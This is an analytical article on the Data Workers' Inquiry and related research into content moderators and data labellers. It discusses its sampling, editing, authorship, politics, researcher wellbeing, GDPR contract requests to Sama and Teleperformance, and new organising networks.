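DAIR, Superrr and data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany are now trying to provide longer-term support through a network called Data Workers United. More than a hundred people attended its online opening event in late November 2026. According to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, it intends to spend two years building a global network that offers training, lets workers exchange experience and supports them in labour disputes. It also wants to draw attention to initiatives led by data workers. The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the Omidyars' philanthropic network, funds the work.

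The new network and the Inquiry share DAIR and Miceli, who speaks for both, though the network is not strictly a product of the Inquiry. Its founders say they were inspired by the DLA, the works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany, and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. At the opening event, someone asked how to organise where no community of data workers exists yet. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised them to start talking to others and collecting information, and a Kenyan worker told them to look for people going through the same thing. The network hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

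## How researchers have used and criticised it

Miceli meant the Inquiry to help data workers and to be a blueprint for other researchers. At least three works from outside the organising team cite Gebrekidan's report on Sama as evidence about working conditions. One of them also discusses the Inquiry's method but uses a different one. The organising team itself has published most of the detailed criticism of the Inquiry.

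### Academic uptake

Two of the three works come from a partnership between the ACMU and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit that helps people find out what data companies hold about them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) maps 17 outsourcing firms, surveys 81 workers and reports that trouble with the local government has kept the ACMU from registering as a union. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment contracts obtained using European law. Both papers cite Gebrekidan on the psychological effects of moderation.

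Tighanimine and colleagues also quote a sentence about including workers in any serious conversation on AI ethics, almost identical to one by Miceli and colleagues. The quotation is only a passing mention, since it repeats an opinion and doesn't draw on the Inquiry's method or findings.

The two papers are not fully independent of the Inquiry. Five ACMU members co-wrote both, and one of them, Mathenge, made the Inquiry's documentary about the union. The Inquiry's *Press Release* announced him and another co-author, Okinyi, as speakers at the project's launch. A third co-author, Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, wrote a mental health care proposal that the Inquiry hosts on its website. The academics in Switzerland evidently found Gebrekidan's report useful, but they worked with people who already knew the project.

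The third work, *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, is a student policy report from the University of Edinburgh with no obvious tie to the organising team. Ankers-Brailsford quotes Gebrekidan throughout, on subjects from the length of breaks to the quality of counselling. She also cites Gebrekidan for the claim that "increasing numbers" of moderators turn to drugs and alcohol. Gebrekidan's interviews cannot support this, because she spoke to one group of former colleagues and did not measure change over time.

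In October 2024, four members of the Inquiry's own team and two data workers formed a panel at a conference in Santiago. The programme, INDL's *The Data Workers’ Inquiry* (2024), listed a discussion of the method's limitations. The 2025 paper on WIRM cites several of the workers' pieces as illustrations but describes no use of the method outside the Inquiry.

Citation counts would be a poor guide to the influence of these pieces. Databases build them mostly from academic reference lists, so they would not record a works council playing the Telus podcast at a meeting or a teacher handing out Ranta's zine. Databases can also miscount written references. Ankers-Brailsford dates Gebrekidan's report to 2024 in the footnotes and 2026 in the bibliography, so a database could treat it as two works.

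Gebrekidan also co-wrote a 2025 conference paper, *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, with Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir, Miceli, Gebru and others. Both PersonalData.IO papers cite it more often than her own report. Its subject may be more relevant to theirs, but researchers also tend to prefer peer-reviewed sources. Miceli and colleagues met the same preference at their own institutions, which did not readily accept podcasts and zines as publications.

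### Whether organised workers can stand for the rest

The Data Workers' Inquiry recruits only people who are already organising, and describes this in its own account of the method as "a decisive sampling criterion". Miceli and colleagues defend the rule on grounds of safety. They do not list representativeness among the method's limitations, although it is probably the most important one for anyone using the findings.

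Workers who join a union or works council have probably seen more go wrong than their colleagues, or mind it more. They may also know more, because colleagues bring them complaints. Either way, the pieces can show that a practice exists, such as the drinking and drug use among Gebrekidan's interviewees, but not how common it is.

Miceli goes further in her essay, writing that the project exposed "the deep-rooted exploitation at the heart of the AI industry". The pieces give this some support. Their authors come from ten countries and worked for different companies, so the problems they describe cannot all be due to one bad manager or firm. But a project that recruits among organised workers will seldom include people from workplaces where there was little reason to organise.

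Pidoux and colleagues know of no official database of data workers in Africa from which to draw a random sample, so a better sample than theirs would be hard to get. The ACMU sent their questionnaire around its own network. Of the 81 people who answered, 67 were unemployed, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Among the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 47 reported a lack of psychological support and 52 a fear of reprisal for speaking up.

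That is several times as many people as Gebrekidan interviewed, so the complaints are harder to dismiss as those of a few friends. It still isn't an estimate for the industry, as Pidoux and colleagues themselves point out. Employers could supply better figures, for example on sick leave or the use of counselling, but they have little reason to.

### Editing and authorship

The organising team itself raises the problem of editing. Miceli writes that every edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal" of the author. According to Miceli and colleagues, Ranta had gathered many interviews with migrant women and felt overwhelmed by turning the transcripts into a story for her zine. The team helped her structure it to balance emotion with "critical structural analysis" and, with her agreement, brought in a professional copyeditor. When the first illustrators' samples disappointed her, the team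 found others, and she chose a designer from Brazil and an illustrator from Germany.

The interviews and the subject were Ranta's, but the zine's argument is partly the team's work. Miceli and colleagues concede that each intervention risked diluting the worker's voice, and that WIRM "does not resolve this tension". The team's five core members are fairly described in the bibliography as editors of the workers' pieces.

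Most first-time authors need editing, and it doesn't make their testimony unreliable, but readers cannot tell what changed. A short note with each piece on who edited it and how heavily would largely solve this. More editing would have helped in at least one case, since Asia's essay is inconsistent about whether he was impersonating an AI companion.

A lawyer vetting a piece to protect its author will tend to advise against accusations that are hard to prove, even where they are true. The published pieces may therefore be milder than what the workers would have said in private, and a company's absence from a piece is no evidence in its favour.

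Miceli and colleagues also recall people asking them, "sometimes pointedly", what they had contributed if the workers were the authors. They answer that they raised the money, trained the workers, arranged the lawyers and helped with the drafts. This is a good answer, but it strengthens the objection about editing because it shows how much help the workers had. The Inquiry's methodology page avoids the problem by calling each piece "the result of a collaboration with workers". Miceli's essay makes the somewhat stronger claim that workers tell their stories "in their own words".

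Pidoux and colleagues, who are outside the project, come close to criticising it. They cite Miceli's essay as an example of work that highlights workers' voices, but say their own approach "goes further" because it makes workers "active co-producers of scientific knowledge". This comparison is harsh on the Inquiry, whose community researchers choose their own questions and sign their own work. In the ACMU study, the academics did the quantitative analysis and then discussed the results with the union.

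But the criticism about academic credit has merit. Five ACMU members are named authors of both PersonalData.IO papers. The Inquiry's paper on WIRM has seven authors, all organisers of the project, and identifies only one of them as a data worker. The 25 community researchers, who "played a decisive role in shaping WIRM", appear in the acknowledgements. Some of them need to stay anonymous, but Gebrekidan and Ranta publish under their own names and could have been named as authors.

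### The project's politics

WIRM starts from Marx's view that workers are the authority on their own exploitation, so researchers who use it assume from the start that workers are exploited. One community researcher, however, openly supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialist ones. Miceli and colleagues write that this made them wonder whether they had taken workers' opinions for granted and whether the method should make room for people who disagree with it, but they leave both questions open. They do not identify the researcher or explain how the finished piece treated these views, so readers cannot check how much room the project made for them.

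The political commitment probably affects which questions the workers ask and what they emphasise. It has less effect on reported pay rates and shift lengths, which other people can check, than on how the workers explain them. Two labellers on the same wage could reasonably disagree about whether it is exploitation or a poor job that is still better than the alternatives. Miceli's statement that the inquiries revealed exploitation throughout the industry is therefore partly a finding and partly a restatement of the method's premise.

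The workers did not agree on what to call themselves. Some moderators in Kenya thought of themselves as tech workers. Those in Germany insisted that they were data workers, because their decisions help to train AI. A group of labellers on gig platforms wanted to stay separate from moderators, who they believed had better legal protection. Miceli and colleagues treat this disagreement as a difficulty for organising. An employee with a works council in Essen and a labeller who waits all day for tasks may want different things from the same campaign.

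### Harm to the community researchers

Revisiting her colleagues' stories of sexual violence for her project retraumatised Ranta, which made the organising team realise that the research itself could do harm. Miceli regrets that the trauma therapist came late, and her regret seems justified, since anyone who had read about content moderation could have foreseen the risk.

The later arrangements are better. Miceli and colleagues offer community researchers counselling during and after their inquiries, but mention none for the co-workers being interviewed, who may have to relive the same events. The fee could also add to the risk, because it is high by Kenyan standards and someone short of money might agree to revisit experiences they would otherwise leave alone. The team discusses money as a source of unequal power and asks how to keep participation from becoming "a euphemism for exploitation",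 but doesn't propose a rule.

### Contracts obtained under data-protection law

Tighanimine and colleagues tried a method of working with data workers that relies less on memory. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria used this right to request their employment records. Three wrote to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that had taken over Majorel, and two wrote to Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands.

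Each worker first listed the data they knew the company had collected. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the workers used a template from PersonalData.IO to ask the company to confirm that it held data about them, then requested particular documents and sent up to three reminders. Teleperformance made them use an online form that did not allow replies, and once sent a link that did not work. Both companies argued at first that Kenyan law applied, but partly conceded when the workers pointed to the companies' European operations.

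Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that the GDPR covers any company that moves personal data into or out of the EU. This is broader than the regulation's wording, under which coverage depends mainly on whether the company has an establishment in the EU or the people concerned are there. The companies' European offices are a stronger basis for arguing that the GDPR applies. No regulator or court has ruled on these requests, so other employers may still refuse them.

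The workers obtained three contracts, a letter of appointment and two NDAs, which the companies had not given them when they were hired. The fifth worker received no contract at all. Tighanimine and colleagues then compared the documents with what the workers remembered:

| Subject | In the documents | In the workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Titles such as "Customer service representative"; one Sama description of duties never uses the words "content moderation" | One Teleperformance worker moderated content, though the company had said the job was translation |
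| Hours | 45 to 48 a week at Teleperformance, with more if the business needs it | When staff were short, people stayed until every task was done, sometimes after the last bus |
| Bonuses | Up to 20 per cent of monthly pay for reaching targets that the contracts do not specify | Some reached their targets and got nothing |
| Place of work | The employer may move staff; Sama may send them outside Kenya | People arrived at work and had to go to another office without notice |
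| Length of contract | Mostly three months to a year; one Sama renewal lasted a week | Workers kept quiet for fear of losing the next renewal |

The documents establish the terms of employment in the company's own words, and a worker can use them in court. They are especially useful for NDAs, because people who never received a copy cannot reliably describe what they signed. Sama's NDA covers information about employees and almost anything about the company's operations. It applies for five years after the job ends, and the company can seek a court order against anyone who breaks it. If Gebrekidan signed the same agreement, it binds her until January 2028, and she published her report in the second of those five years.

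The records also support one of Gebrekidan's figures, a wage of $1.50 an hour. Sama's basic salary of 40,000 shillings a month for a 45-hour week comes to about $1.60 an hour, at 130 shillings to the dollar. An allowance of 20,000 shillings raises the total to about $2.40, so quoting only the basic wage understates what these two workers earned.

The contracts cannot show what happened on a shift. Anyone who read only Sama's description of duties would learn that staff "resolve inquiries empathetically", but not that they watched killings. Readers need testimony like Gebrekidan's to learn that. Only the workers could explain that a short contract kept people from complaining, or that managers ignored the written rules on bonuses.

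The audit is no more representative than the Inquiry, since it involved five people who had all spoken publicly about their work before. It also depends on timing, because Teleperformance said it had deleted appraisals, attendance records and much else after 12 or 20 months. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers, had read Sama's contracts earlier, but with the company's cooperation.

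The two methods would work well together. The Inquiry's authors in Germany, France and Spain could request their contracts without dispute over whether European law applies, and check their recollections against them before publication. Anonymous authors would face a risk, because a request to their employer might attract attention at the wrong moment.

### Guidelines from the DLA and Planetary AI

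The Data Labelers Association has since addressed how researchers and journalists in general behave. It was due to launch guidelines on 23 October 2026 with Planetary AI, a University of Edinburgh project. The two groups call the guidelines "a corrective toolkit for more just research and journalism". Srravya Chandhiramowuli leads Planetary AI's research on data work, according to the notice for her seminar *Beyond the Label, Repairing Data Work, Rethinking AI* (2026).

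According to ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026), an advance notice of the launch, the toolkit responds to "recurring harms" data workers have suffered in academic and media investigations, and calls for researchers and journalists to work with trust, care and solidarity. The notice does not single out the Inquiry. It lists Miceli as a speaker alongside Dorcus Maundu, a co-founder of the DLA, and Rina Chandran, an editor at the news site Rest of World, with Kinyua as moderator. The DLA evidently sees Miceli as someone to discuss the problem with, though her team also helped launch the association.

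These values are too broad to be a strict test, but the Inquiry does well on some of them. It pays workers as researchers, lets them decide how much to reveal, and helped the women whom Ranta found stranded in Nairobi. Its record on care is weaker because the therapist came late. Its open licence spares workers repeated interviews, as intended, but it also lets journalists use a piece without asking its author what he or she actually knows, as Wilkins did when writing about Asia's customers.
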